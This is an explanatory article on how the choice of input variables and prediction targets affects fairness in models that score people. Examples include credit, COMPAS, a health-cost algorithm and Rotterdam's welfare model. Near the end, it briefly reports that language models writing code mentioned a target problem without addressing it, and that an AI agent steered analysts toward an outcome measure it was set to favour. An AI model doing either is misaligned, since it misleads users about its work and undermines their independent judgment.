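# Choosing Input Variables for AI Models That Judge People: Feature Selection as a Fairness Decision

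## Input variables, predictions and measures of fairness

Feature selection is the choice of which attributes of a person a predictive model may use. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to estimate things they cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a patient will need to return to hospital. A model can distinguish between people only by the attributes it is given, so people whose chosen attributes match get the same estimate, even if they differ in other ways. Each attribute is called an input variable, or variable for short, and machine-learning papers call it a feature.

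### From an application to a decision

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. The bank records her income, the age of her oldest credit account, the share of her credit limit that she uses, and her late payments over the past two years. These are the input variables. The target is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, here a payment more than 90 days late. In training, an algorithm uses the records of past borrowers, whose outcomes the bank already knows, to fit a rule that links the variables to the target.

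The textbook chapter *Classification* describes the ideal rule as a lookup table that gives the rate of the outcome among people with each combination of values. If 12 of every 100 borrowers with a loan applicant's values default, her score is 0.12. Real data rarely contain enough people for every combination, so algorithms approximate the table. Either way, the score describes the people who share her recorded values, so it can change when the bank uses different variables. If the bank stops using late payments as a variable, it also groups her with people who paid late more often than she did, and perhaps 16 of every 100 people in that larger group default.

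A threshold turns the score into a decision. The chapter's credit example assumes that a bad loan costs the lender six times what a good loan earns. If p is the probability of default, lending pays when 1 − p is greater than 6p, which means when p is below 1/7, or about 0.14. The applicant gets the loan if her score is 0.12 but not if it is 0.16, even though nothing about her has changed.

A lender can collect a model's input variables itself, buy them, or derive them from variables it already holds. *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation* (Fong, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) lists work history, college major, spending behavior and social network data as variables a lender might buy, and mentions one vendor whose full set would cost more than $15,000 per 1,000 people. An example of a derived variable is a card balance divided by its limit. Derivation can add a skew of its own. Body mass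 index, for example, which is weight divided by height squared, tends to overstate risk for taller people.

A person or an automatic procedure then decides which candidate variables to keep. Automatic procedures commonly rank variables by how strongly they relate to the target, without considering groups. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) tested three such procedures from scikit-learn, a Python library. One keeps a set number of the top-ranked variables and another keeps a set percentage, and both occasionally improved fairness. The third, SelectFpr, consistently made it worse.

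### Protected attributes, proxies and errors

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, for which law or policy prohibits discrimination. If 400 of 1,000 applicants are women, sex divides the applicants into groups of 400 and 600.

A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. If a minority makes up 20% of all applicants but 80% of those from one postal code, postal code is a proxy for membership of that minority. Weak proxies become more predictive when combined. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit reveals little about a person's gender, but a whole browsing history of similar signals can predict it much more accurately.

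Four measures describe how well a model predicts. In the examples, 100 of 1,000 borrowers default, and default counts as the "positive" outcome.

- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags as risky. If it flags 90 of the 900 who repay, the rate is 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses. If it misses 30 of the 100 who default, the rate is 30%.
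- Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If 200 borrowers have a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 of them should default.
- AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. An AUC of 0.8 means that it ranks the defaulter as riskier in 80 of 100 such pairs; guessing gives 0.5.

Unlike AUC, the two error rates depend on the threshold. The names of the errors also depend on which outcome the analyst counts as positive, which is easy to miss. If repayment is the positive outcome, a creditworthy person whom the bank turns away is a false negative. *Classification* warns about this confusion, and its credit case study counts repayment as positive, the reverse of the usage here. Readers of fairness audits need to know which convention each one uses before they compare error rates.

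### Three questions about fairness

People who call a model unfair may mean different things. They may object to a variable itself. For example, many would accept the use of income in a loan decision but reject the use of the debts of the applicant's friends, however well those debts predict repayment. One way to measure this is process fairness, the share of people surveyed who consider every variable in the model fair to use. People may also object that a model violates individual fairness, the requirement that people who are similar in ways relevant to the task receive similar predictions. Or they may object to a group disparity, a difference between groups in predictions, selection rates or error rates.

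Research on fairness has concentrated on groups. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, list twenty fairness measures, of which ten compare groups, five concern individuals and four concern the procedure. The measures for individuals depend heavily on the input variables. Tolan (2018), in *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making*, a working paper of the European Commission's research centre, points out that comparing "similar" people relies on the attributes someone chose to describe them by, and that this choice is not trivial.

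A model can be fair by one standard and unfair by another. If a lender uses only income and repayment history, nearly everyone may accept its choice of variables, but it may still approve one group half as often as another. A lender that approves 30% of each group has equal selection rates, but if it chooses carefully in one group and at random in the other, two people in the second group with identical records can get opposite decisions. A model that gives everyone with the same postal code and income the same score treats similar people alike, as measured by those two variables, but many of them would say that it should not use postal code.

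Group measures also conflict with each other. The best-known case, which Tolan recounts, is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 42% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at nearly the same rate. An invented example shows how both statements can be true. A model gives every borrower a risk of either 10% or 50%, and the bank refuses those at 50%.

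| | Group A (1,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score 10% | 800 people, 80 default | 500 people, 50 default |
| Risk score 50% | 200 people, 100 default | 500 people, 250 default |
| False positive rate | 100 of 820, or 12% | 250 of 700, or 36% |
| False negative rate | 80 of 180, or 44% | 50 of 300, or 17% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet a person in group B who would have repaid is three times as likely to be turned away. A better algorithm would not remove the conflict. Let p be a group's default rate, T the share of defaulters whom the model flags, and F its false positive rate. The share of flagged people who go on to default is then

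Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p)).

If T and F are equal across groups but p differs, this share must differ too, unless the model makes no false positives or catches no defaulters. So when groups default at different rates, an imperfect model cannot equalize both error rates and also have the same share of flagged people default in each group. Someone has to choose which disparity matters more for the decision at hand.

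### What makes a use case sensitive

These conflicts matter little when a model recommends films. A use case is sensitive when the prediction can seriously affect a person's life, the person has little chance to contest it, and the field has a history of discrimination. Tolan describes areas such as credit, health and criminal justice as sensitive, and adds that opaque methods and trade secrecy often make it hard to learn how a machine reached its result.

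Lending meets all three conditions. A refusal can keep a family from buying a home. The scoring formulas are proprietary, so *Classification* cannot establish which target the developers of a major US credit score used in training. American lenders also have a record of redlining, or denying credit to whole neighborhoods because of who lived there.

### Why the variables need a decision of their own

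A list of input variables can disadvantage a group before any training, though developers often treat the list as settled and look for unfairness in the algorithm. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer who selects applicants by whether they attended a famous, expensive university. If few members of some racial groups study there, the variable disadvantages those groups even in a model that contains no error.

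There are many methods for correcting a model afterwards; one survey counted nearly 400. They can reweight the training records, constrain the algorithm or shift the thresholds. What they cannot do is supply a fact that nobody recorded. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, make this precise by splitting each group's expected error into three parts. Bias, in their statistical sense, is error from a model too rigid to fit the group. Variance is error that comes from the accidents of a limited training sample. Noise is what remains even for the best possible model, because the available variables do not determine the outcome. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is

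|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

where N, B and V stand for noise, bias and variance. A more flexible model can shrink the bias terms and more training records can shrink the variance terms, but neither touches N. If the best achievable error is 10% in one group and 18% in the other, a developer who keeps the same variables can close the gap only by making predictions worse than they need to be. Measuring something new is the only other way. Fong and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the variables predict perfectly for the majority and carry no information at all about the minority. No algorithm can then improve accuracy for the minority.

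US credit scores show a milder form of the same problem. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports on 50 million consumers to demographic data and mortgage records. They found that the AUC of a widely used score was 7 to 9% lower for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Neither training a separate model for each group nor weighting the groups differently narrowed the gap meaningfully, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of variables. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans, a short history or past defaults, explained roughly half of the gap. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for all groups cut the disparities in approval rates by up to half. The simulation assumes this equal precision, so a lender would still have to find records that make it possible.

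Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*. They estimated the highest accuracy that any model could achieve at a given level of group fairness, with unlimited data and computing power. On standard test datasets, the best existing fairness corrections came close to that limit. The corrections became much less effective when one group had more missing values than another. This suggests that a developer whose correction has stopped helping should check the data before trying another correction.

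Developers can examine a set of variables before building any model. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) proposes estimating how much group membership still reveals about the outcome once the variables are known, a quantity called conditional mutual information. A value of zero means that the variables account for the whole difference in outcomes between the groups. It does not make the variables acceptable, since a set of near-perfect proxies for race would also bring the value close to zero.

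In *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) recommend delaying the choice of variables by first training on every potentially relevant one, including sensitive ones, and then assessing fairness, because discarding information can harm both accuracy and fairness. The warning is sound, but their general argument is weak. They note that the full model may be fairer than the reduced one, equally fair or less fair, and prefer it because it is at least as fair in two of the three cases. But the number of cases does not show how often each occurs, and the paper reports no experiments that measure this. Even a model trained on every available variable also depends on the institution's earlier choice of which variables to collect.

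*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) objects to researchers who present extra data collection as a neutral remedy. Data collection is often a form of surveillance, and this remedy directs more of it at groups that institutions already watch closely. The mathematical point still holds, but the institution also has to weigh the added surveillance. A lender that asks people with thin credit files for their bank transactions may score them more accurately, but those applicants then give up records that the lender does not demand from anyone else, and none of the error measures reflects this.

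## How the chosen variables decide who counts as similar

When no past borrower matches an applicant exactly, a model has to rely on those who resemble the applicant on the chosen variables. A nearest-neighbor model calculates this resemblance explicitly.

### A nearest-neighbor example

A nearest-neighbor model keeps the records of past people. For a new person, it measures the distance to each record and predicts from the outcomes of the closest ones. This is usually the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each variable. Suppose a lender uses only the closest record and approves an applicant if the person in that record repaid. Each variable runs from 0 to 1, and one of them, "neighborhood", is an index of local house prices.

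| | Repayment record | Income | Neighborhood | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New applicant N | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | unknown |
| Past applicant P | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | repaid |
| Past applicant Q | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | defaulted |

If the lender uses only repayment record and income, the distance from N to P is √(0² + 0.1²) = 0.1, and the distance from N to Q is √(0.5² + 0²) = 0.5. P is closer, so the lender approves N. If the lender adds neighborhood, the distance to P grows to √(0² + 0.1² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.81. The distance to Q stays at 0.5, because N and Q live in equally cheap areas. Q is now closer, so the lender refuses N.

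N's finances and the outcomes of P and Q are the same in both cases. The calculation also doesn't check whether house prices are related to repayment. A plain nearest-neighbor model counts every variable it receives, including useless ones and ones that stand in for race, as neighborhood often does.

Rescaling a variable can have the same effect as adding one. Suppose the lender leaves out neighborhood but records income in thousands of dollars, so N's income is 50 and P's is 40. N is now 10 away from P but still only 0.5 away from Q, who has the same income, so the choice of units leads the lender to refuse N.

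A weighted distance shows what adding and rescaling have in common:

d(x, y) = √(w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + w₃(x₃ − y₃)²).

Here x₁ and y₁ are two people's values on the first variable, and w₁ is that variable's weight. Dropping a variable means setting its weight to 0. In the example, with weights of 1 on record and income, N's closest match is P if the weight on neighborhood is below 0.375 and Q if it is higher. So a developer who includes a variable still has to decide how much it should count. Many developers standardize their variables, giving them all the same spread. This keeps the choice of units from affecting the result, but it also makes a typical difference in house prices count as much as a typical difference in repayment record, and someone should be able to justify that.

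### Trees and regressions

A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the repayment record is above 0.5. Everyone in the same final group, or leaf, gets the same score, which is the default rate among past borrowers in that leaf. A tree that splits on repayment record puts N with P. If neighborhood is available and separates defaulters from those who repaid better than repayment record does in the training data, the algorithm may split on it first and put N with Q. A variable's units don't matter, because a tree uses only the order of the values. A random forest averages many trees, so two people are more similar the more leaves they share.

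A regression multiplies each variable by a coefficient and adds up the results. People with the same total get the same score, however they reached it. Suppose the coefficients are 0.6 for record and 0.4 for income. N's total is then 0.68, close to P's 0.64 and far from Q's 0.38. Now suppose the model is retrained with neighborhood added, and the coefficients become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The totals are then 0.39 for N, 0.77 for P and 0.24 for Q, so N is closer to Q than to P. In ordinary regression, the coefficients adjust to offset any change of units. In penalized regression, which holds coefficients down to avoid overfitting, they do not fully adjust, because a variable with large numerical values needs only a small coefficient and so incurs little of the penalty.

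Unlike the plain nearest-neighbor model, trees and regressions learn from the data how much each variable should count, so they may give a useless variable almost no weight. But these weights reflect only how well a variable predicts the target, not whether it is fair to use.

### Individual fairness as a limit on differences

The comparisons so far describe whom a model does treat alike. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a way to state whom it should treat alike. They start from a similarity metric d, a rule that gives the distance between two people for a particular task. A model M gives each person x a set of chances Mx over the possible outcomes. The model is individually fair if, for every two people x and y,

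D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart the two sets of chances are. One choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the chances.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) illustrates the rule with two college applicants from the same high school who have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The metric ignores wealth, so the distance between them is only 0.01. A model trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The statistical distance between these predictions is ½(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) = 0.2, twenty times the 0.01 limit, so the model is unfair to the poorer applicant.

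The metric is separate from the model's list of variables and can use facts that the model never receives. Suppose a lender's model uses neighborhood and gives N a default risk of 0.6 and P a risk of 0.1, a gap of 0.5. If the metric is the distance on repayment record and income, N and P are 0.1 apart and the gap breaks the rule. If the metric also counts neighborhood, they are 0.81 apart, so the rule allows the same gap and the model counts as fair to N.

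The rule sets only an upper limit on differences in treatment, so it can help detect a variable that should not be in the model, but not one that is missing. People who differ only on a variable that should have been left out will get different scores, which the rule can catch. But if a lender drops late payments from its model, careful payers and late payers with otherwise equal records get equal scores, and a gap of zero always passes. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, gives a related example from taxation: most people would object to a system that taxed the richest and the poorest at one rate and the middle class at another, but the rule does not require dissimilar people to be treated differently.

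The rule is also hard to apply to yes-or-no decisions. Two applicants on either side of a cutoff get opposite decisions, which is a statistical distance of 1, however similar the applicants are. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the model decide partly at random, so that similar people have similar odds. Few lenders would approve loans this way, but lenders can apply the rule to risk scores, as in the example of N and P, and accept that the cutoff will still separate some similar applicants.

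Dwork and colleagues imagine a regulator imposing the metric or a civil rights organization proposing it. The company could then pursue its own goals within the metric's limits. They note that lenders and colleges already use metrics of a sort, such as credit scores or formulas that combine grades and test results, and they argue for making these public.

### The moral judgment inside the metric

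In the admissions example, somebody had to decide that the metric should ignore family wealth. Fleisher argues that this decision is already a judgment about fairness, and gives two cases to support this. In the first, a university trains a model on its past admissions, and the model learns to favor white applicants. This even improves its predictions of who will succeed, because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. In the second, a university practices affirmative action by adding points to Black applicants' test scores, partly because they have had less access to test preparation, and its model learns to admit more of them.

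One can write a metric that counts race for either university, and each model can then satisfy the inequality. The metric for affirmative action would put a white applicant with an SAT score of 1400 close to a Black applicant with 1250. Most people see a large moral difference between the two universities, but the inequality cannot capture it because it takes d as given. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness, since anyone who applies it must already know which differences are fair to count. The old legal maxim that like cases deserve like treatment has the same gap, and lawyers who rarely dispute the maxim still argue over whether two cases are alike.

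The argument is convincing, but it does not invalidate the method. Dwork and colleagues concede that the metric contains a moral choice when they say it may have to be the best approximation that society can agree on. Writing that choice down as a metric lets others inspect it and object. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many disputes about fairness measures look mathematical but are about values. They want people to debate those values openly, because the people a system affects have less access to an argument made in equations.

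For someone choosing variables, the argument means deciding whether it is acceptable for two people who differ only in a given variable to get different predictions. If it is not acceptable for family wealth, then a model that uses family wealth needs a justification other than its accuracy.

Fleisher also objects that similar treatment is not enough for fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar applicants alike, but the able ones can still fairly complain. An experiment in *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) shows how easily a model can meet a requirement of similar treatment. Shah trained a model to predict reoffending from the COMPAS data. Among sampled pairs of similar defendants, 22% had scores further apart than the standard allowed. Shah then moved every score 90% of the way to 0.5, after which none of the sampled pairs violated the standard. Every decision at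 a cutoff of 0.5 stayed the same, as did the accuracy of 68%. But the scores lost most of their information. Their average squared error rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 that would result from giving everyone a score of 0.5.

Another objection is that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then raises her SAT score from 1300 to 1320, and the committee is still undecided. If being undecided means that both are equally far from an ideal applicant, then Claire must be as far from the ideal as she was before the retake, since Bridget's distance has not changed. But Claire's higher score brings her closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can match the committee's judgments. The weak step is treating indecision as equality, since people may also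 hesitate when two distances differ by too little to notice. One version of Ilvento's method allows for this by letting people answer that a comparison is too close to call. That reply is less persuasive if the committee would still be undecided after a gain of 100 points.

Fleisher's remaining objection concerns bias in the people who supply the metric, and it bears on the main proposal for obtaining one.

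### Learning the metric from people

Many people can say whether two defendants seem alike, though few could write down a formula for their similarity. Ilvento proposes to build the metric from such judgments. The method relies on an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter mostly answers easy questions of the form "Is person a more similar to b or to c?" and only occasionally has to give a distance as a number.

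The procedure starts from a reference person, r. The arbiter's easy answers are enough to sort everyone else by distance from r. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for the first and last person in the sorted list. If the two numbers are far apart, the procedure splits the list in half and repeats the step, until it can assign everyone an approximate distance from r. The estimated distance between two people x and y is |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|. If x is 0.2 from r and y is 0.5 from r, the estimate is 0.3. The true distance cannot be smaller than that, though it could be as large as 0.7. Underestimates are safe because a model that stays within a tighter limit also stays within the true one, apart from a small rounding error. They make the model less accurate, though, since they force it to treat some different people alike. Using several reference people and keeping the largest estimate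 for each pair reduces this loss of accuracy.

This proposal partly answers Fleisher. The moral judgments come from an arbiter, who does not have to state a theory of fairness. Fleisher accepts that a metric can usefully collect such judgments. But the judgments still come before the metric, so the proposal does not make individual fairness a definition of fairness. It also raises the practical question of what information the arbiters are shown.

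Choosing which facts an arbiter sees is also feature selection. Ilvento gives the example of a student who took a year away from school. An arbiter who sees only the gap cannot tell an illness from a suspension, so Ilvento suggests letting arbiters ask for more information. In Shah's study, ten annotators judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants. Their cards showed age, sex, charges and criminal history but left out race, although a heading named the group. These design choices meant that the annotators never had to say whether race should count within a pair and never compared a Black defendant with a white one. Shah notes that a standard limited to comparisons within groups would permit a score of 0 for everyone in one group and 1 for everyone in the other. A learned metric also depends on the variables it was learned from. When Shah replaced sex and charge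 degree with two COMPAS scores for a later test, the resulting distances no longer reflected the annotators' judgments.

Arbiters also disagree with one another, but the main version of Ilvento's method assumes a single arbiter or a unanimous group. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, Shah's annotators scored 0.55 for one group of defendants and 0.51 for the other. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) analyzed the answers of 20 Americans who had served on juries. Each participant rated how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend and said whether each defendant should get bail. On average, participants granted bail to 19% of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend, but one granted it to 77% of such defendants and others to none.

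The same study tested whether a metric learned from the ratings worked better than straight-line distance. In a nearest-neighbor model with five neighbors, the learned metrics predicted the ratings for new defendants only slightly better. They were clearly better at identifying which of two defendants was more similar to a third. These results modestly support the idea that people's judgments contain a metric that a machine can learn. However, the participants were estimating risk, so a metric learned from their answers describes whom they consider equally dangerous. If they overestimated a group's risk, the metric would contain that error.

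Fleisher objects that averaging over many arbiters cancels their individual mistakes but preserves any prejudice they share. Fleisher knew of no work on learned metrics that dealt with implicit bias, but Ilvento suggests a check. The system could ask an arbiter whether race should affect a given comparison. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters would judge the same pair with race removed or changed, and a different answer would reveal a problem. The check would miss bias that works through other facts the arbiters see, and Ilvento does not present it as a complete solution. Ilvento leaves the choice of arbiters to philosophy and public policy.

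Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, try to avoid biased comparisons between groups by having people rank candidates only within each group. The method then treats candidates at the same rank in their groups as equally deserving, for example the top tenth of men and the top tenth of women. It would work well for one of their examples, academic hiring, where successful researchers in machine learning collect more citations than equally successful ones in programming languages. But it assumes that the groups are equally deserving overall, and the designer makes that assumption before anyone ranks the candidates.

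Fleisher advises combining a learned metric with group measures, which can reveal a bias that all the arbiters share. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) supports the combination, arguing that both kinds of measure express the same moral concerns and that there are few situations in which both apply and conflict.

### An experiment on race, sex and age

In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) studied public views on whether a similarity metric for defendants should count race, sex or age. They took 14 pairs of real defendants with very similar criminal histories from Maryland court records. In each pair, a model had labeled one defendant low-risk and the other high-risk for a violent crime. The researchers asked 234 people with college degrees whether the different labels were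 fair.

The participants were in four groups, which all saw the same 14 pairs. One group saw only criminal history: the class and type of the current charge, and the numbers of previous arrests and convictions. The other three also saw the defendants' race, sex or age group. The design assumed that opposite labels should look unfair if two people really are similar. If showing race led more participants to call the labels fair, counting race would make the metric worse at detecting unfairness, so the metric should ignore it. At the end, the participants said which facts a model should be allowed to use as inputs.

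| Facts shown | Ratings | Labels rated fair | Participants who would allow the fact as an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 854 | 54.0% | 91.5% (criminal history) |
| Criminal history and race | 798 | 55.9% | 6.0% (race) |
| Criminal history and sex | 784 | 54.2% | 17.5% (sex) |
| Criminal history and age | 840 | 58.5% | 35.5% (age) |

None of the differences between conditions was statistically significant. The largest, between criminal history alone and criminal history with age, had a p-value of 0.06 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.38 after.

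Some participants also explained their ratings. In 11 of the 13 explanations that mentioned race, they called the labels unfair and gave race no role in the judgment. But in about 41 of the 66 that mentioned age, they used it to defend the labels as fair, typically arguing that a younger person has more years left to offend.

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the metric include age and sex and exclude race. Their reasons come mostly from law and policy. US courts examine official distinctions by race most strictly, by sex less strictly and by age least strictly. Age also affects what a criminal record means, because juvenile courts can convict on evidence that adult courts would not accept. A 17-year-old and a 19-year-old who did the same things may therefore have different records. The researchers add that younger people and men are more often violent, so age and sex help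 identify people with similar risks.

For race, the researchers consider two hypothetical defendants who match in every other respect. The model labels the Black defendant high-risk and the white defendant low-risk, which almost everyone would call unfair. A metric that ignores race puts the two at distance zero and is certain to flag them, while one that counts race puts some distance between them and might not. The researchers cite evidence that neighborhood disadvantage can explain statistical links between race and violence, and they argue that a metric should not build in the results of past discrimination.

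The experiment gives little support for this recommendation. The researchers cite the lack of a significant effect as a reason to count sex, but they exclude race, which had no significant effect either. The lack of a significant effect is also weak evidence that there is no effect. Even if all the ratings were independent, the results would be compatible with an increase in "fair" ratings of up to about 7 percentage points from showing race and 9 from showing age. Each participant gave 14 ratings, so the ratings were not independent and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

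A more basic problem is that participants rated opposite labels as fair 54% of the time even when they saw only criminal history. By the study's own reasoning, the starting metric is therefore a poor one. Perhaps participants thought one extra conviction mattered a lot, or perhaps they trusted the model. Either way, it is hard to tell whether adding a variable damages a comparison that participants mostly did not accept to begin with.

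The researchers therefore separate race from age and sex in their recommendation because of their own argument about discrimination and the courts' ranking of the three. Their argument about race is strong, and it doesn't depend on the experiment. The case for including sex is more open to challenge because it relies on a difference in average rates of violence, the kind of evidence the researchers reject for race. More than 80% of their participants also would not let a model use sex at all.

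## Setting the prediction target and listing candidate variables

Developers need to settle the prediction target before they choose variables, because two people can be alike for one prediction and different for another. For example, two patients with the same illnesses are similar if a model predicts health, but not if it predicts hospital bills and only one of them can take time off work to see a doctor.

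Institutions rarely record exactly what they care about, so they train models on something close to it. An employer looking for good employees might define them as people who are rarely late. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* points out that if people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live farther from work, traffic and public transport will make them late more often. The target then counts against them even if they do better work than their colleagues.

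### A health program that predicted costs

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Because these programs are expensive, the health systems use commercial models to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used model at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The model's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its target was each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for enrollment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

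The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and care for white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

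This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. They also simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

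The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
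| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three targets are defensible, and the models differ by only a few percentage points in the costs and illnesses they capture. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first target to the last. The count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need because it misses undiagnosed illnesses, which may be more common among people who see doctors less often.

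The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers kept the same input variables and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgment had reduced the disparity much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that was not statistically significant.

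### What input selection can and cannot repair

Choosing the inputs more carefully would not have solved this problem, because Black patients did cost less than equally sick white patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore rank Black patients lower, and better input variables would make it reproduce the gap more closely.

But leaving variables out can reduce the damage. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital's data to train two models to predict costs. One used 150 variables, and the other used 128, all about current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every program size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

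Suppose a court wants to predict crime but has only arrest records. Two defendants have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. It takes fewer offenses to get the same record there, so that defendant has probably offended less, but is also more likely to be arrested again. If neighborhood has little effect on crime, adding it to the model improves the prediction of arrests and worsens the prediction of crime. The general rule is to drop a variable if, once the model accounts for the other variables, it is positively related to either the recorded outcome or the true outcome and negatively related to the other.

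Nobody has recorded the true outcome, so for arrests, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offenses. Whether including neighborhood helped depended on their assumptions about crime there. They suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people, which may be large enough to compare sets of variables even if it is too small to train a model. The 128-variable model still predicted costs, so an illness that often goes untreated would still have little effect on its predictions.

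### When past decisions change the outcome

A recorded outcome can also mislead because earlier decisions affected it. Suppose a child-protection agency wants to predict which children would be at risk if it did not investigate. Its records include children who did well because the agency helped them. A model trained on all the records may rate similar children as low-risk, which could direct help away from children who benefit from it.

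One remedy is to train only on the cases that the agency did not investigate:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

Here X stands for the input variables, Y for the recorded outcome, T = 0 for no investigation, and Y(0) for what would happen without one. The equation holds only if, among children with the same X, the agency's decision to investigate was unrelated to how they would have fared without an investigation. This condition affects which variables to list, because if staff acted on something worrying in a phone call that nobody wrote down, the cases they did not investigate are safer than they appear from their records.

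Developers cannot rely on a language model to address this problem when it writes the code. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the six models tested in August 2026 addressed the problem in child welfare or health care, while five newer models addressed it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. In 57% of their child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem but wrote code that did not address it. When the prompt gave the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99 to 100% of responses were correct.

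People may not catch the mistake. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favor. It is safer to write down the target and the reasons for it before asking for any code.

### Rotterdam's target and training data

Between 2017 and 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model to help decide which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. The model scored each person from 0 to 1, and the top 10% were at risk of an investigation, which could include a home visit. Even small errors led the city to cut some people's benefits or demand large repayments.

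The Municipality of Rotterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, describes the target as unlawfulness, meaning that a past payment did not match the recipient's actual situation. This puts a forgotten form in the same category as deliberate fraud. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), recipients must report even small changes in their household or finances immediately, through a process that many do not understand. If people with poor Dutch make more mistakes on the forms, the model learns to associate poor Dutch with fraud.

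The training data came from 12,707 past investigations. About half had found a violation, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients. The city had chosen some people at random and others because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a category, such as all men in one postal code. If tips uncover more violations than random checks do, and most tips concern women, the model will learn to score women as riskier even if they break the rules no more often than men.

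The data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Age was still the model's most important variable, and being young raised a person's score.

### Questions to ask about each variable

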